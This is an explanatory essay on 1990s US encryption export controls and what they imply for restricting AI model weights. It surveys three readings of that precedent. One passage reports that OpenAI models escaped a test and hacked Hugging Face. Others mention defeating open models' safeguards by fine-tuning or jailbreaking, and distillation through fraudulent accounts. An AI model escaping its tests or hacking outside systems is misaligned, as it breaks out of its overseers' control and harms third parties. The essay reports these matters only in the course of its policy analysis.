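# The 1990s US export controls on encryption, published source code, and what they imply for AI model weights

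## What the United States controlled: encryption, export licences and the move from arms to trade rules

Until the end of 1996, the United States regulated most encryption exports as arms exports. American companies needed a State Department licence to sell strong encryption products abroad. Companies, programmers and civil-liberties groups fought the rules for most of the decade. Supporters of the encryption program PGP exported its source code as a printed book, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the licensing rules in court. The government moved encryption from the arms rules to the trade rules at the end of 1996, relaxed the controls in 1998 and lifted most of what remained in January 2000.

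The episode has since become a precedent in the debate over whether governments should restrict the spread of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Both supporters and opponents of restrictions cite it. Its relevance to model weights depends largely on what the old rules covered and when they changed.

### Keys, and the arithmetic of guessing them

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of binary digits, or bits. The scrambling algorithm is often public, so secrecy depends on the key. Even if the algorithm has no flaw, an eavesdropper can attempt a brute-force search, trying every possible key until one produces readable text. A key of *n* bits can take 2ⁿ values, so each added bit doubles the work.

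In the mid-1990s people outside government began to do this to the 40-bit keys that US rules allowed abroad. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report by an expert committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, describes two cases. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to break a message sent to Netscape's online order form. He found the key in eight days, after trying just over half of the possible keys. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. That machine tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try them all. Scaling the student's figure up to longer keys gives the following, where the last two rows are calculations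 rather than reported tests.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time for that one machine to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 2⁵⁶, about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | about 2,700 years |
| 128 bits | 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years |

Using more machines shortens the search in proportion. A thousand of those computers, costing $83 million at the student's price, would try every 56-bit key in under three years, and faster chips or purpose-built hardware would take less time. The same thousand machines would need about 10²² years for a 128-bit key, and no foreseeable progress in chips would make that search practical. So 40-bit encryption, the usual "export-grade" kind, protected against little more than casual snooping. Encryption is strong when its keys are too long for anyone to try them all with the computers of the day. 128-bit keys indisputably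 met that standard. The 56-bit keys of DES, the US government's own data encryption standard, were borderline, and much of the bargaining over the rules concerned them.

### Source code, object code and model weights

Programmers write source code in a language that other programmers can read. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the form a computer runs. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a 2026 Harvard Law Review essay on access to AI models, describes object code as "the inscrutable version actually executed by a computer". An engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but the process is slow and difficult.

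Export officials distinguished source code from object code because source code is easy to change. A foreign buyer who has the source code of a product with 40-bit keys may be able to lengthen the keys and recompile it. According to the National Research Council, when the State Department released a software product from the arms rules, it usually released only the object code and kept the source code under control, although the two did the same thing.

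Model weights resemble both source code and object code but fit neither category well. They are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and together with the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers combine) they are enough to run it. Like object code, they are used directly by a computer, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. But programmers neither write them directly nor compile them from source code. Developers do write source code for the training run and for the software that loads the finished model, but that code does not contain what the model has learned. Weights resemble source code in that whoever has them can change the model, by training it further on new examples.

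Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and users send the model questions and get answers over the internet.

### Licensing encryption as a munition

American export law had, and still has, two main sets of regulations. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) under the Arms Export Control Act, and these apply to everything on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses, and it maintains the Commerce Control List. The office in charge at Commerce was then the Bureau of Export Administration and is now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes the same division today, with the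 Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the statute behind the Commerce rules.

The Munitions List included encryption hardware and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". The ITAR also controlled "technical data", meaning information about cryptography not yet built into a product. The State Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, claimed control even over programs that contained no encryption but had an interface that let users add it, although the regulations did not mention such programs. Imports were unrestricted, and the Clinton administration said it did not want a law against encryption at home, as *Basic Principles of Current National Cryptography Policy* records.

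Each export of an item on the Munitions List needed a decision by the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls. An exporter who was unsure which list applied could ask the State Department for a ruling, known as a commodity jurisdiction. A great deal hung on the answer, as the National Research Council's comparison of the two lists makes plain:

| | Munitions List (State) | Commerce Control List (Commerce) |
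|---|---|---|
| What puts an item on the list | Inherently military character, in broad categories | Performance above stated parameters |
| Approval before export | Required | Generally not needed |
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Narrow and specific |
| Comparable products available abroad | State may ignore them | Commerce must consider them |
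| Review by a judge | None | Available |

Some categories of product could be exempted from the arms rules. The best known was mass-market software that used the RC2 or RC4 algorithm with 40-bit keys, which was covered by a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association. To qualify, a vendor encrypted test data with a key supplied by the State Department and sent back the result. If it matched, the product moved automatically to the Commerce list. The committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

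Products made only for banking and money transactions could use keys of any length. Commerce also controlled products that checked a user's identity or detected tampering but did not keep data secret. Exports for use in Canada generally needed no licence, and from early 1996 travellers could take encryption abroad temporarily for their own use. The State Department also usually granted licences for stronger encryption to American-controlled firms abroad and to banks, for their internal communications. No regulation set out this practice, so companies could not be sure in advance that they would get a licence.

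The controls also affected software they were not meant to target. Kerberos, which verifies who is logging in to a computer network, circulated on the internet as source code and could encrypt as a secondary function. To avoid the controls, most sites that offered it removed all the cryptographic code, including the code that verified users. As far as the committee knew, nobody had obtained a formal decision on whether a version that could only verify users would have been exempt.

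### What counted as an export

Shipping a disk of encryption software to Paris was plainly an export. It was harder to say whether putting the software on the internet, or sharing it with a foreign colleague in the next office, also counted. The Commerce Department answered both questions when it took over encryption controls, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996).

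Posting encryption software on an internet site that people abroad could reach counted as exporting it, even if nobody abroad downloaded it, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions. For this, the site had to check that the address of every computer requesting the file was in the United States, warn the recipient about the export controls, and have the recipient acknowledge the warning. Any other method required the Bureau's written approval.

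The EAR treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, such as a colleague, as an export. This is usually called a "deemed export", and the current regulations treat it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the current rule covers technology and source code but not object code.

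The 1996 definition of an export was narrower for encryption software than the general definition. Within the United States, only a transfer to an embassy or affiliate of a foreign country counted as an export. Encryption *technology*, meaning the know-how rather than the program, stayed under the general definition, so an American company could still need a licence before a foreign engineer on its staff worked on encryption.

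### Interception, and the Clipper proposal

Senior officials told the National Research Council's committee that interception would become harder in the long run whatever they did. According to the committee, the controls served to delay the spread of strong encryption, which preserved the government's ability to read foreign communications for a time. The controls also helped the government learn about the industry and gave it some influence over what the industry produced. Vendors who wanted to export a product had to disclose what it could do, and licensing decisions shaped what was sold around the world.

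The police also worried that if Americans bought good encryption at home, lawful wiretaps would yield nothing intelligible. Export rules could not address this. In its *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994), the White House said that encryption protects companies' secrets and people's privacy, but that terrorists, drug dealers and other criminals can also use it.

The administration responded with the Clipper chip, which it announced on 16 April 1993 in the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993). The chip encrypted telephone calls more strongly than many products then on sale. It used key escrow, in which agents chosen by the Attorney General would hold the information needed to reconstruct each chip's key and give it to officials with legal authority for a wiretap. Federal agencies would use the system, and private buyers could if they wished. AT&T said it would build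 the chip into its products. In February 1994 the administration added that key-escrow products could be exported (White House, 1994), which let companies export stronger encryption than the rules otherwise allowed if the government could obtain the keys.

Clipper was a chip for telephones, but the bargain reappeared in the export rules for software. In August 1995 the administration proposed to move programs with keys of up to 64 bits to the Commerce list if the keys were "properly escrowed". The following year it more often used the term "key recovery", which was looser and covered any arrangement that let officials with legal authority read the decrypted text without the user's help or knowledge.

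### From the Munitions List to the Commerce list, 1996

The rules had been loosening in small steps since 1983, when the State Department first allowed exports to several users under a single licence. The large change came on 15 November 1996, when President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026 and a memorandum that transferred control of all encryption exports to the Commerce Department, except for items designed or adapted for military use. In the memorandum (White House, 1996), Clinton cited the spread of encryption in civilian life and the economic importance of the market as reasons for the transfer, but insisted that exports could endanger national security and must stay under control.

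The Departments of State and Commerce both published their rules on 30 December. State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) says that the transfer "does not result in the decontrol of any of these items". Encryption did remain controlled, because Commerce withheld most of the advantages its rules gave other exports. The Bureau of Export Administration required a licence for every destination but Canada unless an exception applied. Elsewhere in the EAR, the availability of comparable foreign products ("foreign availability") counts in an exporter's favour, but the President made that provision inapplicable to encryption. He determined that exports could do harm even where foreigners already had equivalent products, and that no court could examine the question without exposing classified information.

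The EAR also exempt published information and software, under what is now called the published exclusion. Encryption software lost that exemption too. The Bureau's stated reason was that it controlled such software for its capacity to encrypt, not for any information it might convey. A printed book of encryption source code was still not subject to the EAR, although the same code on a diskette was. The Bureau reserved the right to control printed code that a machine could scan.

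The new rule did make some exports easier. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could get through a one-time review in seven days. Companies could export products with key recovery to all but seven countries (Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria) after a review of the product and the arrangements for holding the keys. For two years, until the end of 1998, they could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they committed to developing or selling products that had it. The Bureau would check their progress against an agreed plan every six months before renewing permission.

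### The relaxation of 1998 and the rules of January 2000

Two rules in 1998 dropped most of those conditions for one class of customer at a time. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), in force from 22 September, let banks and financial institutions in approved countries receive general-purpose encryption with keys of any length after a one-time product review. Vendors no longer had to promise key recovery. Several companies had asked the Bureau to restore the ordinary treatment of foreign availability and published software, but it did not.

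The second rule took effect on 31 December 1998 (Federal Register, 1998). It let companies export 56-bit products to all but the same seven countries after a technical review, and it abolished the key-recovery plans and the six-monthly checks. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies could have encryption of any key length for internal use. Insurers, health-care users and online merchants in the approved countries could also have encryption of any key length, within limits. Merchants could use it to protect orders and payments but not general messages, and the exception excluded foreign governments.

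In September 1999 the White House announced a broader change, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into force on 14 January 2000. American companies could then export encryption of any key length to any individual, firm or other non-government user outside the seven countries. The Bureau still reviewed most products first, but a company could normally ship to these customers 30 days after filing a complete request. Retail products, which the Bureau identified by factors such as sales volume and how the vendor distributed them, could also go to foreign governments. Sales of other products to governments still needed a licence. American companies could also share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United States without a licence.

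Publicly available source code faced the lightest controls. If its author did not demand a fee or royalty for commercial products built on it, anyone could export it without review, and people who posted it on an open website no longer had to screen who downloaded it. Exports to the seven countries were still prohibited, but the Bureau stated that an open posting would not by itself count as knowingly exporting to them. In return, the Bureau asked exporters to send it a copy of the code or its internet address by the time of export, which they could do by e-mail.

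## Three readings of the precedent

The US government had given up most of its encryption controls by January 2000, but people disagree about why, and about whether the same reasons apply to model weights. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) framed the question as whether restricting open models is like restricting exports of nuclear weapons or like the repealed bans on public-key cryptography. Public-key cryptography lets strangers exchange secret messages, and online banking now depends on it.

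The answers fall into three rough groups, though these overlap and some writers belong partly to two. According to what may be called the futility reading, controls on weights will fail as controls on published encryption code did. According to the difference reading, the precedent is a poor guide because weights are so unlike encryption code in cost, function and danger. According to the chokepoint reading, governments can do nothing about weights after publication but can do a good deal beforehand, through controls on developers or the supply of chips.

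### The futility reading

*Because We Can* (Weeraman, 2026) bases its case on OpenBSD, a free operating system whose team organised its work so that American export law would not apply to it. Theo de Raadt led the project from Canada. OpenBSD's version of the Blowfish cipher came from Germany, and the team built its releases in Sweden, Canada and Germany. The project openly recruited non-American cryptographers. Weeraman also repeats a story that American developers crossed into Canada to write code so that they could contribute legally.

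The argument runs as follows:

1. In the 1990s American controls did not keep strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it, because programmers abroad wrote their own and anyone could copy the result.
2. Weights are also files that anyone can copy at almost no cost, and companies outside the United States already publish capable models.
3. A control that determined people can get round still binds everyone who obeys it, including domestic companies and the people who defend computer systems.
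4. Controls on published weights will therefore cost more than they achieve.

Weeraman uses evidence from the 1990s to argue that foreigners got strong encryption despite the controls, and that the restrictions burdened American vendors and their overseas customers. Weeraman bases the claim about weights on today's AI industry, particularly Mistral in France and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in China.

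OpenBSD is good evidence that strong encryption was available beyond the reach of US controls, but weaker evidence that the controls achieved nothing. Weeraman claims that export-grade keys "made no difference to anyone who was determined", but most people who used encryption abroad were not determined and used whatever came with their software. The National Research Council's committee described the purpose of the controls as delay, and a government that fails to keep strong encryption from determined programmers can still read much of everyone else's traffic for some years.

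*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on frontier AI export controls, says the encryption controls failed as knowledge spread through academic publication and open-source software and as pressure from industry mounted. These causes are different, because if lobbying ended the controls, the reason may have been that they were expensive for American companies, whether or not they were limiting the spread of encryption. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, written by a security practitioner, gives the popular version of the history, that nobody can put export controls on mathematics once researchers have published it and competitors can rebuild it. This is wrong as a description of the law, since the ITAR did control technical data about cryptography, but it is more plausible as a claim about enforcement. R Street's *Model Panic* compares open-weight models with open-source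 cryptography and grants that both carry risks, but asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can get it easily.

Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, extends the argument to weights that their developers keep secret. He is responding to a report that recommends guarding weights against theft, for example by keeping copies on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access. Muffett thinks this is fine advice for a company's personnel database but useless for frontier models. He lists three things that people tried and failed to control: cryptography, copied music and films, and the source code of Unix, an operating system AT&T owned.

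Most of his argument is about Unix. AT&T gave universities the source code under severe legal restrictions, but people largely ignored them and passed copies around, and by about 1995 the free system Linux had become a credible replacement. On this account, AT&T lost its advantage because other programmers wrote Linux and gave it away, not because the Unix source code leaked. Whether anyone can do the same for a frontier model depends on how much it costs to train one, as supporters of the difference reading emphasize.

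Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, also conclude that denial fails, though they never mention 1990s encryption. They wrote after the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's closed-weight models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and led the company to switch both off for everyone. Most of their evidence comes from chips. They argue that the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed after three years of tightening controls on advanced processors. They add that Chinese open-weight models made up under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and roughly 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. That figure measures popularity, which can reflect a low price as well as quality.

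They also point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the order did not produce this substitute, but the timing shows that one existed. Their case does not depend on PGP or OpenBSD, so it would hold even if the encryption controls turned out to have worked. Graylin and Rosenwasser want the United States to keep its models open to the world and regulate them at home. An essay in Just Security adds that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push other countries towards Chinese models.

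The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, also objected to the June order, but mainly on grounds of rights. In its June 2026 statement, EFF argues that the encryption cases helped establish that code is speech, that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns, and that export controls are especially open to abuse when officials impose them without clear standards. It suspects that the government may have been punishing Anthropic. This argument relies on what the courts recognised in the 1990s, so it would hold even if export controls worked perfectly. EFF also makes a futility argument, that rivals were already catching up with Mythos, but gives it less weight. It concedes that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI "may ultimately justify limited regulations", if they are rational and evenhanded.

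### The difference reading

Seger and colleagues made an early version of this case in 2023. According to *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the research field, they warned that unrestricted access to weights could help people bypass a system's security measures. The survey also reports that the prevailing view at the time was that releasing models did not yet pose significant risks, so the worry was mostly about future models.

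By 2026 writers were applying the argument to current models and ones they expected soon. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that open-weight models are quickly catching up with closed ones, that nobody can recall them after release, and that users can defeat their built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (training the model further) or jailbreaking (wording a request so that the safeguards miss it). A July 2026 essay in Lawfare argues that open models become far more dangerous as they become more capable. It expects them to be capable before long of the kind of hacking done by OpenAI's models, which had just escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models.

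Put together, the argument is:

1. In the 1990s a small group of programmers could write strong encryption from published mathematics. Training a leading AI model takes computing power that few organisations have.
2. Encryption software keeps information secret. A general-purpose model can do many things, such as finding flaws in other people's software or helping to design a weapon.
3. The danger rises with the model's abilities, and neither the developer nor a government can undo a release.
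4. What happened to encryption controls is therefore little guide to what would happen to controls on weights.

This argument uses the 1990s only to describe what encryption software was and what making it required. Someone who accepts the argument can think the encryption controls failed or succeeded without changing their mind about model weights.

Training a powerful AI model costs far more than a volunteer project like OpenBSD could pay, but a large company or a government can easily afford it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recalls that DeepSeek said it had trained the model that alarmed investors in January 2025 for $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. Imitation may be cheaper still. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built its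 open-weight model Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, the cost of training Fable did not stop Moonshot from copying much of what Fable could do.

The contrast is clearer in function, because an AI model may be able to generate export-controlled technical information, which no encryption program could do. An essay in Just Security on AI outputs and export rules argues that a detailed design for a missile guidance system poses the same risk whether it appears in a chat window or a leaked document. It describes a test by the Law Reform Institute and a specialist who had done commodity jurisdiction analyses for the State Department. They assessed whether publicly available frontier models could produce information that the ITAR would probably control, and concluded that the concern was not hypothetical.

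The dangers of encryption and model weights are harder to compare, because officials in the 1990s thought encryption was dangerous too. It is more useful to ask what a particular release adds to what people can already get, which Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* calls the marginal risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives an example. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, which is evidence against the view that open models are too weak to matter. But DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models performed comparably, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have denied little to a person who could download the others.

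Someone can hold that weights differ from published source code without wanting to ban their release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, see significant risks that governments have largely failed to address, but think technical safeguards, new standards and a better-prepared society could reduce them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, go further towards control. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and they cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. Graylin and Rosenwasser reject the nuclear comparison because enriched uranium can be physically contained, while a commercial model is a service that hundreds of millions of people already depend on.

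### The chokepoint reading

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also rejects the nuclear comparison, at least for the weights themselves. It says that weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges" (the machines that enrich uranium) because anyone can distribute a digital file instantly. It accepts that the 1990s controls failed for that reason and recommends moving control to the hardware.

The position can be set out in four steps:

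1. In the 1990s the United States could not hold back encryption code, because people could copy it.
2. Published weights are just as easy to copy. Their developer cannot call them back or make users keep the safeguards.
3. Before publication the developer still decides who gets the weights, and training a leading model takes advanced chips, which are physical goods that officials can trace.
4. Controls should therefore apply to the decision to release or to the supply of chips, and not to copies already in circulation.

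Only the opening claim comes from the 1990s, and supporters of the futility reading cite the same history. The argument doesn't need that claim, since a developer obviously cannot recall a file from thousands of strangers' computers. The claim about chips depends on a difference from the 1990s, when encryption software ran on ordinary computers sold everywhere, so the government had no scarce hardware to withhold.

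Khawam (2026) summarizes the position in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. He writes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". His opening example, the June order to Anthropic, shows why it matters who holds the weights. Anthropic could shut down the models because they ran on servers it controlled, but a letter to Z.ai could not have disabled copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded.

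Writers who share this general view disagree about which chokepoint to control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* favours chips, backed by safety tests before release and other safeguards in case one fails. It warns that governments could use control over chips for censorship. To limit that risk, it proposes that several countries must agree before anyone activates a restriction, with public logs, independent audits and powers that expire unless renewed.

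Other proposals focus on the developer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that every step before release matters more because release is irreversible. *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* proposes that developers assess each model and choose a suitable way to release it. Most models would stay open to everyone, while one that could help design a biological weapon might go only to vetted researchers, with an industry body or government agency checking the developer's judgement. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but would still require their developers to reduce risks to acceptable levels.

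Stout thinks the best place to act is the API, the interface through which customers send requests to a closed model. The company running it can watch for fake accounts and suspicious patterns of use. He cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Better policing of the API could slow distillation, but it would not stop a foreign laboratory from training a strong model on its own and publishing it.

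Chips may be less of a chokepoint than they look. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still produced a highly competitive model by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. Stout calls chip restrictions expensive speed bumps, and repeats the government's allegation that Moonshot reached controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. 80,000 Hours stresses that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and that Chinese laboratories could not keep up as they do without American help. These accounts are compatible, because controls on chips can slow a rival without stopping it. Stout says the value of the delay depends on how the United States uses it.

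Another difficulty with rules on release is that a government can bind only the developers within its reach. A Chinese proposal of October 2026 makes it less certain that somebody abroad will always publish, as supporters of the futility reading tend to assume. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that draft changes to China's list of controlled technologies would cover some advanced large models. The thresholds include 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of computing, two trillion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Consultation runs until 15 November.

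ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies have had to register since 16 October, even though the list is not yet final. It also finds the draft unclear about what would count as exporting a model, so it is too early to say whether posting weights online would need a licence. If it did, the Chinese government could block releases from the most important foreign source of open-weight models.

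### The six questions in dispute

The disagreements come down to six questions.

1. Did the encryption controls fail? Many supporters of the futility and chokepoint readings assume so. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), a paper on cybersecurity export controls, describes a gradual liberalisation in which the European Union abolished encryption controls among its members in 2000 and the Clinton administration then eased its own towards them and other Western countries. That history is consistent with failure, but also with a policy that had bought some years and outlived its use.

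2. Does the form of the artefact matter? The 1996 rules treated a printed book of code more leniently than a diskette. Weights are a harder case, since printing them would not turn them into something people can read.

3. Are weights speech? EFF sees the same concerns as with encryption code, and Mark and Scher think weights probably fall outside the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the matter unclear and would build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

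4. What does the law reach? The essay in the Harvard Law Review suggests that the published exclusion, now section 734.7 of the EAR, might have given even Anthropic a way out of the June order. If the exclusion covers open weights, officials would have to change the rules before they could control them.

5. Can others make the same thing? National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* cites the US government's own evaluators, who put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026 and in July judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. To a supporter of the futility reading, that lag is too short to justify the cost of controls. To a supporter of the chokepoint reading, it may be exactly what the controls are for.

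6. Who gains from release? In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, argues that dissidents and journalists need models they can run privately, because a company that hosts a model can read their requests and a government can demand them. The same privacy protects a criminal, and the developer cannot cut either of them off.

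## Whether foreign encryption defeated the controls or the controls bought time

Whether the encryption controls failed depends on what they were for. If the aim was to keep good encryption from any foreigner who looked for it, they were failing by 1990, when an Australian programmer restored the encryption that the makers of an American program had removed for export. If the aim was delay, as the National Research Council's committee described it, a list of foreign products is weak evidence that the controls failed, because what matters is how many people used those products. For most of the decade, industry and government did not address each other's arguments, with companies counting foreign products and officials asking who was buying them.

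### Counting foreign products

In May 1993 the Software Publishers Association, the trade body for makers of personal-computer software, commissioned the first serious survey of encryption products around the world. Walker presented the results to a House subcommittee that October (Walker 1993, *Testimony*). According to Walker, the administration had been claiming that the controls had not lost American companies any sales because customers had no foreign products to buy instead.

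Walker's team looked for products that encrypted text, files and data, and left out telephones and fax machines. They concentrated on products that used DES or something equivalent, because American companies could not freely export such products. They worked from product literature, the trade press and appeals on the internet, and telephoned vendors when the technical details were unclear. By October they had found 264 foreign products from 21 countries, of which 123 used DES. In his *Oral Testimony* (1993), Walker added that the team had confirmed 200 of the 264 products and was still checking the rest.

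They also ordered DES file-encryption programs from Israel, Britain, Denmark and Germany, and everything arrived within days. Walker called the programs first-rate. He had an interest in the result because he ran Trusted Information Systems, a security company that the rules kept from exporting its own products, but anyone could have repeated the purchases.

Officials from the Commerce Department and the NSA met the team in July and seemed satisfied with the method. Later that month, a government representative told an advisory board that showing foreign products were available was not enough, and that their effect on the market had to be assessed. Walker took this for stalling and pointed out that for other goods Commerce asked only whether a foreign product existed. His complaint about unequal treatment was fair, but the effect on the market was a better test of whether the controls worked.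 The Software Publishers Association's *SPA Press Release* (1993) had claimed that the controls produced lost sales "without any improvement in national security", but a count of foreign products could not establish that the controls had failed to improve security.

Walker's company continued the survey until the end of 1997. Two years later, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues updated it at George Washington University and published the results as *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999). They asked for information on mailing lists and newsgroups, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. In three weeks they found 149 new products, bringing the total to 805 from 35 countries. At least 167 of the 805 used an algorithm with longer keys than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed lobby, paid part of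 the cost. The project grew directly out of Walker's survey, so the two counts are not independent evidence.

*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise during a later dispute, over whether governments should require a way into encrypted products. It found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. Readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter supplied much of the list, which reached about 600 products before the team added others from app stores, Wikipedia and the code-hosting site GitHub.

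| Survey | Foreign products | Foreign countries | US products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, October 1993 | 264 | 21 | 288 |
| The same survey, December 1997 | 656 | 29 | 963 |
| Hoffman and colleagues, 1999 | 805 | 35 | not recounted |
| Schneier and colleagues, 2016 | 546 | 54 | 304 |

These counts are all lower bounds, and they must have grown in the 1990s partly because people kept looking. Very few of the 1999 products were still on the 2016 list, and the market had changed almost completely, so the lower count in 2016 does not mean that foreign encryption had declined.

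The surveys show that a foreigner who wanted DES in 1993, or something stronger in 1999, could buy it. Schneier and colleagues also say the 1999 survey showed that the controls had done nothing to reduce availability, but it could not show that, because nobody knows how many products would have existed without controls or how many people would have used them. The survey also counted products, not users, so a utility with fifty customers would count as much as a web browser with millions. Schneier and colleagues concede that American products were still the most widely used, so a rule that weakened them would mostly affect people who did not care enough about surveillance to switch.

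The evidence on the quality of foreign products is thinner than the product counts suggest. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable on average, based on those the survey team had bought or downloaded over the years. The 2016 survey relied on marketing material. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues quote, was more sceptical, warning that some foreign products labelled as DES might be less secure than claimed. It also found that the label was enough to win sales, since customers had no way to check it.

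### An Australian Kerberos and an Australian SSL

Eric Young was responsible for two of the best-documented foreign versions. The first was a version of Kerberos, MIT's program for verifying logins, which relied on DES. MIT's stripped-down export version was known as Bones. Gilmore (1994), in *Export request (CJR) filed for Kerberos Bones*, writes that MIT had removed both the encryption routines and every point where the program called them to encrypt data. The remaining program would run but could not protect anything.

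The file name dates Bones to 4 January 1990. To replace the missing encryption, Young, then at Bond University in Queensland, wrote his own version of DES, whose design the US government had published in 1977 as a federal standard. He followed MIT's manual page for its encryption library so that his routines would accept the same instructions as the originals. He then put the calls to those routines back into Bones.

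By the end of August, Young had a working copy of Kerberos rebuilt from Bones. Only the encrypted versions of two commands were unfinished, one for logging in to another machine and one for copying files to it. Kohl (1990), in *Eric the Young*, forwarded Young's progress report to MIT's Kerberos developers. Young released the program as eBones on 12 September, and Oxbrow (1990), in *KB kerberos (export Bones.tar.Z)*, announced it to the Kerberos mailing list the next day. People could download the DES routines, the changes that restored the calls to them, or the whole program with both included.

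Young's DES routines were not yet compatible with MIT's, and he had been able to test the program on only one type of computer. He planned to fix the incompatibility by comparing his routines with MIT's object code, which the American company Digital was about to ship with its Ultrix operating system.

The program spread anyway. In October 1991 a Swiss user wrote to the list that he already had a DES library and needed only a clean way to attach it to Kerberos. Oxbrow (1991), in *Re: kerberos outside US*, pointed him to eBones. *KERBEROS* (eay, 1995), a note for users of Young's library, lists copies on servers in Australia and Finland. Developers of the free operating system FreeBSD added eBones in September 1994, according to the file history around Young's *libdes* (1993). In January 1994 Gilmore was still asking the State Department whether he could export Bones, the version without encryption,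 which MIT had left on a public server.

Young's other project mattered more in the long run. Netscape had designed a protocol called SSL to encrypt traffic between a web browser and a website, so that people could send credit-card numbers over the internet with some safety. In *Re: SSLeay*, Young (1995) told the cypherpunks, a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts, that he had started writing a free version at the beginning of April. By August it had been online for a month or two and could already communicate with Netscape's own servers and browsers. He had written it entirely from publicly available material, nearly all of it outside working hours. His colleague Tim Hudson added it to a browser, a web server and several other programs. They called the library SSLeay, after the protocol and Young's initials.

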